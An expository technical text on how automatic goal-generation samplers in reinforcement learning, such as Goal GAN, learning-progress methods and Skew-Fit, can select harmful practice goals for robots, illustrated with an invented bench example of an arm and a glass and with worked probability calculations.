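# Unsafe and unintended goals in automatic goal-generation curricula

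## Agents that set their own practice goals

In an automatic goal-generation curriculum, a program called the goal sampler, rather than an engineer, picks the goals that a robot or software agent practises. Most samplers favour goals that the agent reaches only some of the time, or states that it has seldom visited, because practising those tends to teach it the most. Neither criterion measures harm, so a sampler can pick a goal that is new to the agent and suitably difficult, but that nobody wants it to practise.

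In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues warn that robots free to decide what they learn may develop behaviour that is useless or that hurts people, two problems that need different remedies.

### Reinforcement learning with a goal as input

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward per attempt. A discount factor γ often makes later rewards count slightly less. Ordinarily there is one reward function, so the agent learns one task.

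A goal-conditioned policy takes the current state and a goal as inputs and chooses actions to reach that goal. One neural network can then learn many tasks, since the same state paired with a different goal produces different actions. The goal space is the set of all goals the agent can express. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) lists target coordinates, target images and sentences such as "grow any blue object" among the forms goals take.

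Training also needs a test of success. The usual one has a map φ from states to goals, which picks out the part of the state that the goal is about, and a tolerance ε. The agent has reached goal g when φ(s), for the current state s, lies within ε of g:

$$r(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \|\phi(s) - g\| \le \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (Pfammatter, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward to train simulated quadrupeds and robot arms. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses a reward of 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside it, which marks the same states as successes.

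Such a reward is easy to write down but sparse, meaning that the agent receives nothing for most steps of most early attempts. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that it may be hard to tell whether an agent in a maze is getting closer to its goal, but easy to tell whether it has arrived. They also tried a reward based on straight-line distance from the goal, but their simulated four-legged robot ended up not moving at all.

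The map φ discards information, which matters for safety. For the four-legged robot, 41 numbers describe the state, but only two describe the goal, which is the horizontal position of the body. The robot earns the same reward for any posture and any path, as long as its body reaches the goal position within the time limit.

### One turn of the training loop

Take an invented case. A robot arm stands at a bench with a wooden block in the middle and a drinking glass near the front edge. A camera tracks both objects. A goal is a target position for one of them, anywhere in the camera's view, which includes some of the floor. The map φ reads off the position of whichever object the goal names. Training then follows the general loop that Colas and colleagues set out:

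1. The sampler draws a goal, say "block at the left end of the bench".
2. The policy drives the arm for a limited number of steps. The limit is necessary because some goals are out of reach; Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, built a timeout into their early system for this reason.
3. The program compares the block's position with the goal and assigns the reward.
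4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Many systems add hindsight relabelling at this point, which means training on a past attempt as if the state it reached had been the goal.
5. The sampler updates its records, for instance of how often the arm reaches goals like this one, and the loop starts again.

The loop produces a changing sequence of goals called the goal curriculum. The score in step 3 is the same whether or not the arm knocks the glass over on its way to the block.

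### Why samplers exist

The simplest sampler draws goals uniformly at random. It wastes most of its draws because many goals in a typical goal space are invalid, meaning that no possible state of the environment corresponds to them. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) gives the example of a robot that sets itself the goal of moving a ball 100 units in each direction when the ball is in an enclosure 10 units across. In the paper's experiments with a real robot, large parts of the goal space were unsolvable, and the robot started with no information about which parts.

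Other goals are valid but not feasible. A goal's feasibility is the probability that the current policy can reach it, and a goal is feasible if that probability is above zero. An attempt at an infeasible goal earns no reward, so a method that learns only from reward learns nothing from it.

The waste grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Florensa and colleagues trained a simulated point to reach positions in a space where it could move only within a narrow strip. The strip filled 20% of the space in two dimensions but less than 0.1% in six, and performance under uniform sampling fell as the number of dimensions rose.

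Uniform sampling can still fail after the impossible goals are removed. When Pfammatter and colleagues drew starting points and goals uniformly from free space only, the success rate in one maze stalled at about 40%, probably because few draws landed in the narrow passages. On a task in which an arm moves a ring from one peg to another, uniform sampling did pass 95% success, but it took about four times as many training iterations as their own curriculum. Training with no curriculum did worse, succeeding only in a few runs of the simplest maze.

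Researchers have built samplers that pick goals by how much the agent stands to learn from them. Florensa and colleagues' Goal GAN generates goals of intermediate difficulty, Skew-Fit gives more weight to rarely visited states, and other samplers use learning progress, the rate at which competence at a kind of goal is changing. These methods can select harmful goals. For example, a clumsy robot arm working at a bench will occasionally knock a glass near the edge to the floor. Early in training, "glass on the floor" may therefore have a middling success rate when most useful goals still have a success rate of zero, so a sampler that looks for intermediate difficulty may choose it for practice.

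### Autotelic agents

The idea of a machine that sets its own practice goals comes from developmental robotics, a field that models how infants and children learn. Baranes and Oudeyer had robots generate goals in a task space and return more often to regions where their competence was changing. They tested the method on a jointed arm, a walking quadruped and an arm with a flexible fishing rod. They expected the reachable region to be a small part of the whole space, and they didn't want an engineer to have to mark its limits. That makes sense if the aim is learning, but it conflicts with safety, because marking limits is one of the main things a cautious designer can do.

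Forestier and colleagues called this family of methods intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes. "Intrinsically motivated" means that measures such as novelty or progress drive the practice, rather than an outside task. Their robot was a humanoid torso with one working arm and two joysticks in front of it. One joystick steered a second robot, which could hit a ball. Nobody gave the humanoid robot a final task. It worked on goals of increasing complexity, and the simpler skills helped it learn to use one object to move another.

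Colas and colleagues combined this tradition with deep reinforcement learning and proposed the word autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that represent, generate, select and pursue their own goals. In the simplest designs, engineers define the goal space and the reward, and the agent only selects among goals. In the most autonomous designs, the agent also learns which goals exist and what counts as reaching them. Either way, the trained agent has a policy and a goal space, which together form what the survey calls a repertoire of skills.

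It is unclear how much of this will reach working robots. Van Lier and colleagues distinguish systems that find their own way of doing an assigned task, systems that also set their own sub-goals, and open-ended learners whose only assignment is to learn as much as possible. They think open-ended learning is far from what most applied robotics needs, because people build robots for particular purposes. But they expect its techniques to help where tasks are loosely specified or surroundings change.

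Language-model agents can also choose their own goals without a goal-generation curriculum. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding assistant control of a body on a small simulated island and assigned it no task, only a disposition to be curious. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each, and they climbed hills, stacked blocks, invented sports and ran experiments on the island's physics. One threw a ring it had been using into the ocean. The loss was temporary because the experimenters restored the island every hour, but a real bench has no such reset.

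### The glass near the edge

Four different situations at the bench can all look like "the curriculum went wrong".

"Glass on the floor" is a harmful goal because achieving it is damaging or forbidden, however the arm does it. Even with careful technique, the glass will end up broken or where someone could step on it.

Suppose the sampler instead sets the arm to nudge the block back and forth between two spots a centimetre apart, for thousands of attempts. This goal is unintended, because the designers did not want it practised, but it is useless rather than harmful. (Harmful goals are unintended too.) Forestier and colleagues deliberately placed objects that the arm could not affect in their robot's surroundings, including two that moved at random, like a cat and a dog playing. Goals about those objects would have wasted practice time without doing any damage. A check for harm should allow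 such goals, leaving the sampler to avoid them.

Now suppose the goal is "block at the front corner" and the glass is in the way. The arm sweeps the block straight along the edge, knocks the glass over, and receives a reward of 1. The harm comes from the route rather than the goal, and nobody could find it by reading the goal, because φ records only where the block ended up. A designer can write the route into the goal, but only by thinking of the hazards beforehand. For example, Forestier and colleagues describe goals for a wheeled robot in which the reward covers the movement of a ball, the robot's distance from the walls, and the energy it spends.

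After training, the goal sampler can be removed, but the policy remains. An arm that has practised pushing things off the bench still has a harmful skill, and anyone who can enter a goal may be able to call it up. The arm could also have learned the skill by accident. Forestier and colleagues note that a learner which tries to push an object to the right, and pushes it left by mistake, learns how to push it left. The agents that Cloos and colleagues studied kept their skills as written notes, and generally did better on later tests than agents without the island experience. Deleting the notes on a technique impaired the task that needed it, but a neural network has no corresponding line to delete.

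### Cost and the constrained decision process

Since the reward has no term for the glass, the standard remedy is to record safety violations during an attempt with a separate number, called cost. At the bench, the cost could be 1 at the step when the glass falls and 0 at every other step.

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with costs and limits added. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to the mathematician Eitan Altman's work of 1999. With one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

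$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

The agent should collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below a threshold d. Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and a is the action at step t. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and threshold.

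A common way to solve the problem is to train on r − λc, the reward minus the cost weighted by λ. The algorithm raises λ when expected cost is above the threshold and lowers it when expected cost is below. The advantage over a fixed penalty is that the designer states how much harm is tolerable instead of guessing how much reward a glass is worth.

This constraint is weak because it limits only an expected value. In an invented example with d set at 0.01 and no discounting, it permits an average of one broken glass per hundred attempts, so a training run of 100,000 attempts could break a thousand glasses without exceeding the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast this with an instantaneous constraint, which the agent must satisfy at every step. An instantaneous constraint is much stricter and harder to learn under, so engineers often enforce it with an external safety filter that corrects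 or blocks actions.

A goal curriculum adds another averaging problem, which the survey does not discuss. If the designer computes expected cost over all the goals that the sampler draws, the average can hide a dangerous goal among safe ones. If the agent breaks the glass half the time when pursuing one goal in fifty, and never when pursuing the others, the average is again 0.01 and the curriculum passes. A separate limit for each goal would catch the dangerous one, but it requires a cost estimate for every goal, including those the agent has hardly tried.

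### The designer's decisions, in order

The designer first chooses a sampler, which determines what kinds of goal will come up often, and then limits the goal space. If goals can specify only positions on the bench top, the agent has no way to express "glass on the floor" as a goal.

Some goals within the limits will still be bad, such as "glass one centimetre from the edge". The designer can add a harm filter that rejects or down-weights such goals before the arm attempts them. The designer can then constrain the attempt itself with costs, thresholds or blocked actions. These constraints protect the glass when the goal refers only to the block.

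Testing comes last. It has to cover the goals the sampler proposed, the damage done during practice, and how the finished policy behaves under goals that a user might set but the sampler never proposed.

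## Samplers that prefer goals of intermediate difficulty

One large family of samplers picks goals that the agent reaches sometimes but not reliably. These samplers score goals in several ways, and the choice of score affects how much the agent practices a dangerous goal.

### How Goal GAN picks goals

Florensa and colleagues designed Goal GAN to maximise coverage, which is the policy's success rate averaged over all the goals in a test set. Write R^g(π) for the probability that policy π reaches goal g within the time limit. At training iteration i, the goals of intermediate difficulty are

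$$\text{GOID}_i = \{\, g : R_{\min} \le R^g(\pi_i) \le R_{\max} \,\}$$

with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 in all the paper's experiments. The lower threshold excludes goals that yield almost no reward. The upper one stops the agent from rehearsing what it has already mastered.

The program can't observe R^g directly, so it estimates it as the fraction of attempts at g that succeeded in the latest round of training. This estimate is coarse because most goals get four attempts or fewer. With four attempts, the measured rate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so a rate between 0.1 and 0.9 means at least one success and one failure. Any lower threshold under 0.25 and any upper threshold over 0.75 would produce practically the same curriculum.

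Each attempted goal gets a label y, which is 1 if the goal is in the band and 0 otherwise. The labels train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks with opposing objectives. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into a goal. The discriminator D gives any goal a score. Their losses are

$$\min_D \; \mathbb{E}_{g}\big[\,y_g\,(D(g)-1)^2 + (1-y_g)\,(D(g)+1)^2\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[(D(G(z))+1)^2\big]$$

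$$\min_G \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,D(G(z))^2\,\big]$$

where g ranges over the goals from the previous iteration. Training moves the discriminator's score towards 1 for goals in the band, and towards −1 both for goals outside it and for anything the generator produces. Training the generator shifts its output towards goals that the discriminator scores at 0, halfway between the two. An ordinary least-squares GAN lacks the middle term, the one for goals outside the band. Florensa and colleagues added it so that the networks could also learn from bad examples, since good ones are scarce.

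A full iteration runs as follows:

1. The generator produces 200 goals, and the program adds random noise to each coordinate.
2. The program draws another 100 goals uniformly from a replay list of goals from earlier iterations, so that the policy doesn't forget how to reach them.
3. The policy trains on all 300 goals.
4. The program labels each goal by its success rate.
5. The two networks train on the new labels.
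6. The program adds new goals to the replay list if they are further than the tolerance ε from every goal already on it.

An untrained generator would mostly produce goals that the untrained policy never reaches. Florensa and colleagues therefore run the policy first, record the states it visits, and train the generator to produce similar goals. In the bench example from the previous section, the arm's early accidents would become its first practice goals, including "glass on the floor" if the arm knocks the glass to the floor.

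### What Goal GAN achieved

The main experiments used the ant, the four-legged robot from the previous section. It has eight motors and had 500 time steps to bring its body within half a metre of a target. It trained in an open square 10 metres across and in a U-shaped maze. Averaged over 10 runs with different random seeds, Goal GAN learned faster in both settings than four alternatives: uniform sampling, uniform sampling with a distance-based reward, asymmetric self-play (in which a second learning agent proposes the goals) and SAGG-RIAC, a learning-progress sampler. The comparison favoured self-play because it did not count the second agent's training attempts.

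Florensa and colleagues ran two further variants to test whether the difficulty band itself mattered. In one, they trained the GAN on every attempted goal regardless of its label, and the policy learned more slowly. In the other, an oracle drew goals uniformly from the reachable area, tested each one and rejected those outside the band. This rejection sampling takes orders of magnitude more attempts, so it is useless in practice. However, it estimates the best result the method could achieve, and Goal GAN came close to that result.

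It did so even though only about 20% of its goals were in the band, a share that held steady as the policy improved. The other 80% or so were too easy or too hard. A designer who has identified the hazards in the band therefore still doesn't know everything the agent will practise.

Florensa and colleagues also trained a simulated point to move around a maze with several branching paths, where the goals of intermediate difficulty form separate clusters. The generator followed the clusters without being given their number. Coverage was 0.014 at the first iteration, 0.53 at the tenth, 0.78 at the thirtieth and 0.98 at the hundredth. This is an excellent result for a maze with no hazards, but if there were hazards, the same coverage would mean that the agent had learned to reach nearly all of them.

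*Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2023) describes Goal GAN's adversarial training as unstable and notes that the generator can drift far from the goals the agent can reach. *TeachMyAgent* (Romac, Portelas and colleagues, 2021), which presents a benchmark for automatic curricula, notes that Goal GAN, unlike some learning-progress samplers, needs an expert to define what counts as mastering a task.

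### Learning progress

An intermediate success rate doesn't show that the agent is improving. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, argue that Goal GAN can therefore get stuck on unlearnable goals whose success rate has stopped changing inside the band, though they did not measure this. For example, if the arm has to slide a block to a spot where the surface is so uneven that it succeeds at random half the time, the success rate stays at 50% and the goal never leaves the band.

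Learning-progress samplers score the change in competence instead of its level. SAGG-RIAC, the system that Baranes and Oudeyer built, divides the goal space into regions and subdivides a region once it has collected enough attempts. Each attempt gets a competence value Γ, typically the negative squared distance between the goal and the point where the attempt ended, with a value of 0 when the two are close enough. The interest of a region compares the older and newer halves of its last ζ attempts:

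$$\text{interest} = \frac{1}{\zeta}\,\Big|\sum_{\text{older half}} \Gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} \Gamma\,\Big|$$

The program sets about 70% of goals by picking a region, with a higher chance for regions of higher interest, and then choosing a random goal inside it. It draws another 20% from anywhere in the space. For the remaining 10%, it picks a region by interest and sets a goal close to the goal that had the worst result there.

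The absolute value means a fall in competence is as interesting as a rise. Baranes and Oudeyer included it so that a robot would return to a region where it had lost a skill, for instance after a part of its body broke.

ALP-GMM, from Portelas and colleagues, needs no regions. After each attempt, the program finds the most similar task it has tried before and compares the total rewards:

$$\text{ALP} = |\,r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}\,|$$

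ALP stands for absolute learning progress. The program fits a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, to the 250 most recent tasks and their ALP scores. It draws new tasks mostly from clusters with a high average score and picks 20% of tasks at random.

Portelas and colleagues tested ALP-GMM on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, with each task defined by the height and spacing of its obstacles. With a short-legged walker, for which most courses were impossible, the policy trained with ALP-GMM mastered 14.9% of the test courses after 20 million steps. An adapted version of the older region-splitting method reached 8.6%, and a curriculum designed by hand with knowledge of the courses exceeded 20%.

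*Self-Paced Absolute Learning Progress as a Regularized Approach to Curriculum Learning* (2023) warns that ALP-GMM's score can be high without any real learning. A short calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the success rate is stuck at p. The rewards from two attempts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. With all-or-nothing rewards, ALP-GMM therefore favours intermediate difficulty even where the agent is learning nothing, so the coin-toss goal could trap it too. SAGG-RIAC is less exposed to this noise because it averages over many attempts.

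Choosing goals by difficulty and choosing them by learning progress can lead to much the same curriculum. When Florensa and colleagues replaced their difficulty band with learning progress on the ant tasks, the policy learned at a very similar rate. Learning progress needed more attempts because the program had to measure success on each goal before and after a policy update. *TEACH* (2025) uses a related score, based on how much the policy's learning progress varies over recent time steps.

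### Value disagreement

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a Q-function, a network that predicts the total reward the agent will collect from a given state, action and goal. Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement*, train three of them independently and use their disagreement as the score. The program draws a batch of candidate goals at random and computes the standard deviation σ of the three predictions for each one. It then picks a goal with probability

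$$P(g) = \frac{\sigma(g)}{\sum_{g'} \sigma(g')}$$

where the sum covers the whole batch. For a goal that the agent has mastered, all three networks predict a high reward, and for a hopeless goal they all predict a low one. They disagree most about goals that the agent has begun to reach by luck. At the start of training, the networks' random initial weights make them disagree everywhere, so the sampler is close to uniform.

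Zhang and colleagues tried the method on 18 tasks with sparse rewards, including ones with robot arms, a robotic hand and mazes. On most of them, the method needed fewer attempts to learn than the alternatives. It was also more efficient than Goal GAN on two ant tasks from the Goal GAN paper, even though the comparison didn't count the attempts Goal GAN used to label goals.

Scoring goals by how much the three networks disagree should handle the coin-toss goal better than a difficulty band does. With enough data, the networks should converge on the same intermediate prediction, which should lower the goal's score.

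### Recent methods

*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) keeps the 0.1 to 0.9 band but measures difficulty after the agent has had time to adapt. The method, ULEE, is for agents that will later face unfamiliar tasks and have several attempts to adapt to each, so it defines difficulty as the failure rate over the last few episodes of a longer run. The practising policy isn't given the goal and has to infer it from the rewards.

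A second policy explores each environment first and supplies the candidate goals. Its reward at each state is the predicted difficulty of that state as a goal, so training drives it towards places that are hard to reach. A third network predicts this difficulty from recent results. The program then picks uniformly among the candidates in the intermediate-difficulty band, or among all candidates if none fall within it.

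Pappalardo tested ULEE in small simulated grid worlds containing rooms and objects. Within 20 episodes, the trained policy reached more than twice as many unfamiliar goals as a random policy or one trained with DIAYN, an older method for learning skills without rewards. The policy still failed at hard tasks, earning no reward on 60% of tasks in two of the three benchmarks even after adapting. The results are averages over four seeds.

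Pappalardo worked only in simulation, but two features of the design would matter on a physical robot. First, the exploring policy has to visit a state before that state can become a candidate goal, so it may do damage before any check on practice goals can run. Second, ULEE's default goals are counts of each kind of object in the grid, so at the bench it could set a goal of having one fewer glass and would treat that goal like any other.

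*Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Salt and Gallagher, 2025) selects goals without a generator and discriminator. Its model predicts which states the agent is likely to reach from its current one, and the program discards candidates that are too probable or too improbable. In a large maze with 72 goals, the basic method achieved a coverage of 0.272, compared with 0.188 for uniform sampling. A variant reached 0.351 by favouring the more probable of the remaining candidates and adjusting the cut-offs to the agent's recent success. All three figures were obtained after a search over training settings, so they reflect well-tuned performance, and a typical run may do worse.

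### Why harm does not affect the score

All these scores depend on how often, how closely or how predictably the agent reaches its goals. If "block at the left end" and "glass on the floor" have the same record of successes and failures, a difficulty band treats them identically, even though only the second is harmful. The proportion of harmful goals among those the agent practices therefore follows their proportion among the goals that score well, which depends on how hard the harmful goals are. Goals that can be reached by accident, like the broken glass, tend to enter the band early, and harmful goals that take skill enter later.

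This conclusion comes from the formulas. The Goal GAN experiments contained no hazards and recorded no safety costs, so their results can't show how often the sampler chose harmful goals. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement, though for a different type of curriculum. It showed that a curriculum guided by reward alone placed most of its early goals inside a maze's hazard zone.

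There are two partial exceptions. Baranes and Oudeyer allow the competence value in SAGG-RIAC to include constraints, such as a limit on energy use, and a designer could add damage as another constraint. But their typical formula leaves constraints out, and Florensa and colleagues had none to include when they ran SAGG-RIAC on the ant. The other exception is the two-legged walker, which loses 100 points if its head hits an obstacle. Its falls affect the ALP-GMM score, but not in a way that steers practice away from them.

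### How the hazardous share can grow

In an invented example, a goal space is divided into 100 cells of equal size. At some point in training, 25 cells are in the difficulty band and the other 75 are too easy or too hard. Practice is hazardous in five of those 25 cells and nowhere else. The sampler draws new goals uniformly from the band.

Training continues until the agent has mastered 15 of the safe cells, which then drop out of the band. We assume that the hazardous cells stay in it and that no new cells enter.

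| | Cells in the band | Hazardous cells in the band | Hazardous share of new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| Later | 10 | 5 | 50% |

Uniform sampling over the whole space would have kept the share of hazardous goals at 5%. Sampling from the band raises it to 20%, because the band excludes 75 safe cells, and then to 50% as the agent gets better at the safe goals. With 200 new goals per iteration, the number of hazardous goals rises from 40 to 100.

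A real Goal GAN is less precise. If only 40 of its 200 goals land in the band, the number of hazardous goals rises from 8 to 20. The other 160 include no hazardous goals only because the example assumes that every hazardous goal lies inside the band.

The growth in the hazardous share assumes that the hazardous cells stay in the band. If the agent masters them at the same rate as the safe ones, they leave too, and the share doesn't grow. But the agent can then reliably reach five hazardous goals. A designer who sees the hazardous share falling should check whether the agent has stopped attempting those goals or has become good at them.

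### How a safety penalty changes the band

Designers often respond to damage by subtracting a penalty from the reward, but a moderate penalty can produce more practice near a hazard than either no penalty or a severe one. The goal "block at the front corner", with the glass in the way, illustrates this with invented numbers. Without a penalty, the arm sweeps along the edge, succeeds 95% of the time and soon moves on to other goals. With a moderate penalty, it moves more cautiously and sometimes runs out of time, so its success rate settles at 60%. The goal then stays in the band, and the arm keeps practising next to the glass. A severe penalty might make the arm avoid the corner, which would push success below 10% and remove the goal.

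The same thing can happen when the goal itself is harmful. Suppose reaching "glass on the floor" adds 1 point and breaking the glass subtracts κ points. If κ is above 1, the arm scores higher by leaving the glass alone. But if it still knocks the glass down by accident in 15% of attempts at the goal, the success rate is 15%, which is inside the band.

Pushing the true success rate below the threshold doesn't remove a goal completely either, because the label depends on so few attempts. With four independent attempts and a true success rate of 5%, the chance of at least one success and one failure is

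$$1 - 0.95^4 - 0.05^4 \approx 0.19$$

so Goal GAN would label the goal as suitable about one time in five. The calculation gives the same answer for a true rate of 95%, which means that harmful goals the agent has mastered can return to the band as well.

There is a good case for keeping some hazardous goals. The arm can learn through practice to place a block at the front corner without touching the glass. Breaking glasses in simulation does no real damage, so the designer may want a penalty that keeps this goal in the intermediate band. On a physical bench, however, mistakes break real glasses. If the goal itself is harmful, more practice only improves an unwanted skill.

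Penalties can also increase a learning-progress score. For example, a walker might complete an obstacle course half the time for 250 points, and otherwise hit its head, lose 100 points and finish with −50. Two attempts would then differ by 300 points half the time, so the average ALP-GMM score would be 150 even if the walker weren't improving. Without the 100-point penalty, a fall would end with 50 points and the average score would be 100. The penalty teaches the policy to avoid falls, but it also makes the sampler pick this course more often.

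Damage can have a similar effect. If the arm cracks its gripper against the glass, its success rate nearby will fall, and SAGG-RIAC will respond by selecting more goals there. Castanet and colleagues prove a comparable property for their sampler, which combines a prediction of success with a model of the states the agent has already reached. When the environment suddenly changes, the sampler returns to the affected goals. They present this as an advantage, and it is one for an agent that needs to relearn a blocked route, but it would lead an arm with a cracked gripper to make more attempts beside the glass.

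### Harmful goals on the replay list

Goal GAN's replay list can keep the agent practicing a harmful goal long after the generator has stopped producing it. Florensa and colleagues give only the distance test as a rule for adding goals to the list, and they describe no rule for removing them. A third of all practice goals come from this list to stop the agent from losing old skills, which would include harmful ones.

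If the replay list in the 100-cell example holds one goal from each of 50 cells, including the five hazardous ones, and the program draws 100 goals from it at each iteration, about 10 will be hazardous. Blocking hazardous goals at the generator wouldn't change that number, so a designer who adds a harm filter partway through training has to apply it to the replay list as well.

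## Samplers that prefer rare states

Another family of samplers favours states that the agent has seldom visited, regardless of how often it succeeds at reaching them, so that practice spreads over everything the environment allows. An accident that has happened only once or twice therefore ranks very high as a goal.

The fullest theory of such a sampler comes from Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*.

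### The objective behind Skew-Fit

Pong and colleagues wanted a robot to practise alone, without a reward for any particular task, and afterwards to reach whatever state a user asked for. This requires that the robot's attempts end in as many different states as possible, and that the goal determine which state each attempt ends in.

Both requirements can be put in terms of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$,

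$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Let S be the state in which an attempt ends and G the goal. Then H(S) is the variety of end states, and H(S | G) is the uncertainty about the end state that remains for someone who knows the goal. Skew-Fit's objective is the difference between them, called the mutual information, which splits in two ways:

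$$I(S;G) = \mathcal{H}(S) - \mathcal{H}(S \mid G) = \mathcal{H}(G) - \mathcal{H}(G \mid S)$$

The second split is the useful one because it separates the sampler's effect from the policy's. H(G) measures goal diversity, which the sampler controls. H(G | S) measures the uncertainty about which goal the robot was pursuing, given where it ended up. It is zero if the policy always reaches its goal. Ordinary goal-conditioned training already reduces H(G | S), so Skew-Fit only has to supply diverse goals.

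The formula treats states as interchangeable labels, so harm makes no difference to it.

### Weighting, resampling and refitting

The most diverse distribution of goals is the uniform one, but the program can't draw from it directly because the set of valid states is unknown. When goals are camera images, for example, nearly every possible array of pixels is meaningless noise. The program has a record of the states the robot has visited. These are all valid, but most lie close to where the robot starts.

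Skew-Fit corrects the imbalance with weights. If p(s) is the density of visited states around s, then weighting each state by 1/p(s) makes crowded and empty regions count equally. Computing p(s) exactly would take an accurate model of both the environment and the policy, so Skew-Fit substitutes q(s), the density under a generative model from the previous round. The weight is

$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

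Setting α to −1 applies the full correction. Values closer to 0 apply a milder correction, which does less damage when q is inaccurate. Setting α to 0 would leave the record unchanged.

Each round has four steps:

1. The program draws goals from the current generative model, and the policy attempts them.
2. The program collects N of the states that the robot visited.
3. It computes the weight of each state and divides by the total, which turns the weights into probabilities:

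$$p_{\text{skewed}}(s_n) = \frac{w(s_n)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} w(s_m)}$$

4. It resamples the states with these probabilities and refits the generative model to the result.

The next goals come either from the refitted model or directly from the reweighted states, and hindsight relabelling can use the same distribution. In their experiments, Pong and colleagues used a variational autoencoder as the generative model. This is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and can generate new examples. They trained it without weights at first because its early density estimates were too poor to rank goals.

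The sampler can give a state a weight only after the robot has visited it. The robot therefore breaks the first glass by accident, but it may break later ones because the sampler selected a broken glass as the goal.

### The boost to a rare accident

Suppose, in an invented example, that every attempt at the bench ends in one of three ways. Nothing moves in 90% of attempts, the block moves in 9%, and the glass breaks in 1%. The three outcomes take up equal volumes of the state space, and the generative model has learned their frequencies exactly, so q = p. An outcome with frequency p then gets a share of the new goals proportional to

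$$p \times p^{\alpha} = p^{\,1+\alpha}$$

With α = −0.5 this is the square root of p. The three square roots are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives the second row of the table. If the robot then reaches its goals exactly, those shares become the frequencies for the next round, and the program takes square roots again.

| | Nothing moves | Block moves | Glass breaks | Entropy (bits) |
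|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies at the start | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Goals after one round, α = −0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 1.12 |
| Goals after two rounds, α = −0.5 | 53% | 30% | 17% | 1.44 |
| Goals after one round, α = −1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 |

In a thousand attempts, the number of goals that require a broken glass rises from 10 to about 170 after two rounds, or to 333 after one round with the full correction. Each row scores higher than the previous one on the measure that Skew-Fit maximises.

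A real robot would miss some of its goals, so the share would grow more slowly. If half of its attempts to break the glass fail and nothing moves, the share after the second round is about 13% instead of 17%.

Skew-Fit boosts rarer accidents more. Suppose there are two outcomes of equal volume, and one happens once in 10,000 attempts. One round at α = −0.5 raises the rare outcome to about 1% of goals, a hundredfold increase. By contrast, if a legged robot falls over in 90% of its attempts, Skew-Fit will set fewer goals of lying on the ground than a sampler that draws evenly from the robot's record. The danger is therefore greatest with harm that has been rare so far, including harm that earlier safety work has made rare.

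### Convergence to the uniform distribution

In the exact case, where q = p and the robot reaches its goals, each round replaces p with a distribution proportional to p^(1+α). Pong and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge to the uniform distribution over valid states whenever −1 ≤ α < 0. They assume that the set of valid states has finite volume and that the first distribution covers all of it. They show that each round raises the entropy unless the distribution is already uniform, and that entropy is highest for the uniform distribution.

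They prove less when q only approximates p. If log p and log q have a positive covariance over the visited states, which roughly means that the model rates common states as common, then there is some range of negative α that raises the entropy. The range may be narrow, and the proof doesn't say how narrow. Getting from there to convergence takes further assumptions:

- The number of samples per round is unlimited.
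- The policy and the generative model respond continuously to changes in the distributions they learn from.
- The end states are at least as diverse as the goals. Without this condition, a policy could ignore its goals and stay in one place.
- The policy has some chance of ending in every valid state.

Pong and colleagues note that occasional random actions can satisfy the last condition if the robot can get from any state to any other. A robot that has broken a glass can't get back to a state where that glass is intact. The condition can still hold if somebody puts a new glass on the bench between attempts, but then the robot can break another glass on each attempt.

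The theorem doesn't mention harm, but its consequence for harm is simple. If goals are uniform over the valid states, then

$$\text{share of goals that are harmful} \;=\; \frac{\text{volume of harmful valid states}}{\text{volume of all valid states}}$$

This share is one half if goals are positions of the glass and the camera sees equal areas of floor and bench top. It could be higher if goals are images, because the shards of a broken glass can lie in far more arrangements than an intact glass can.

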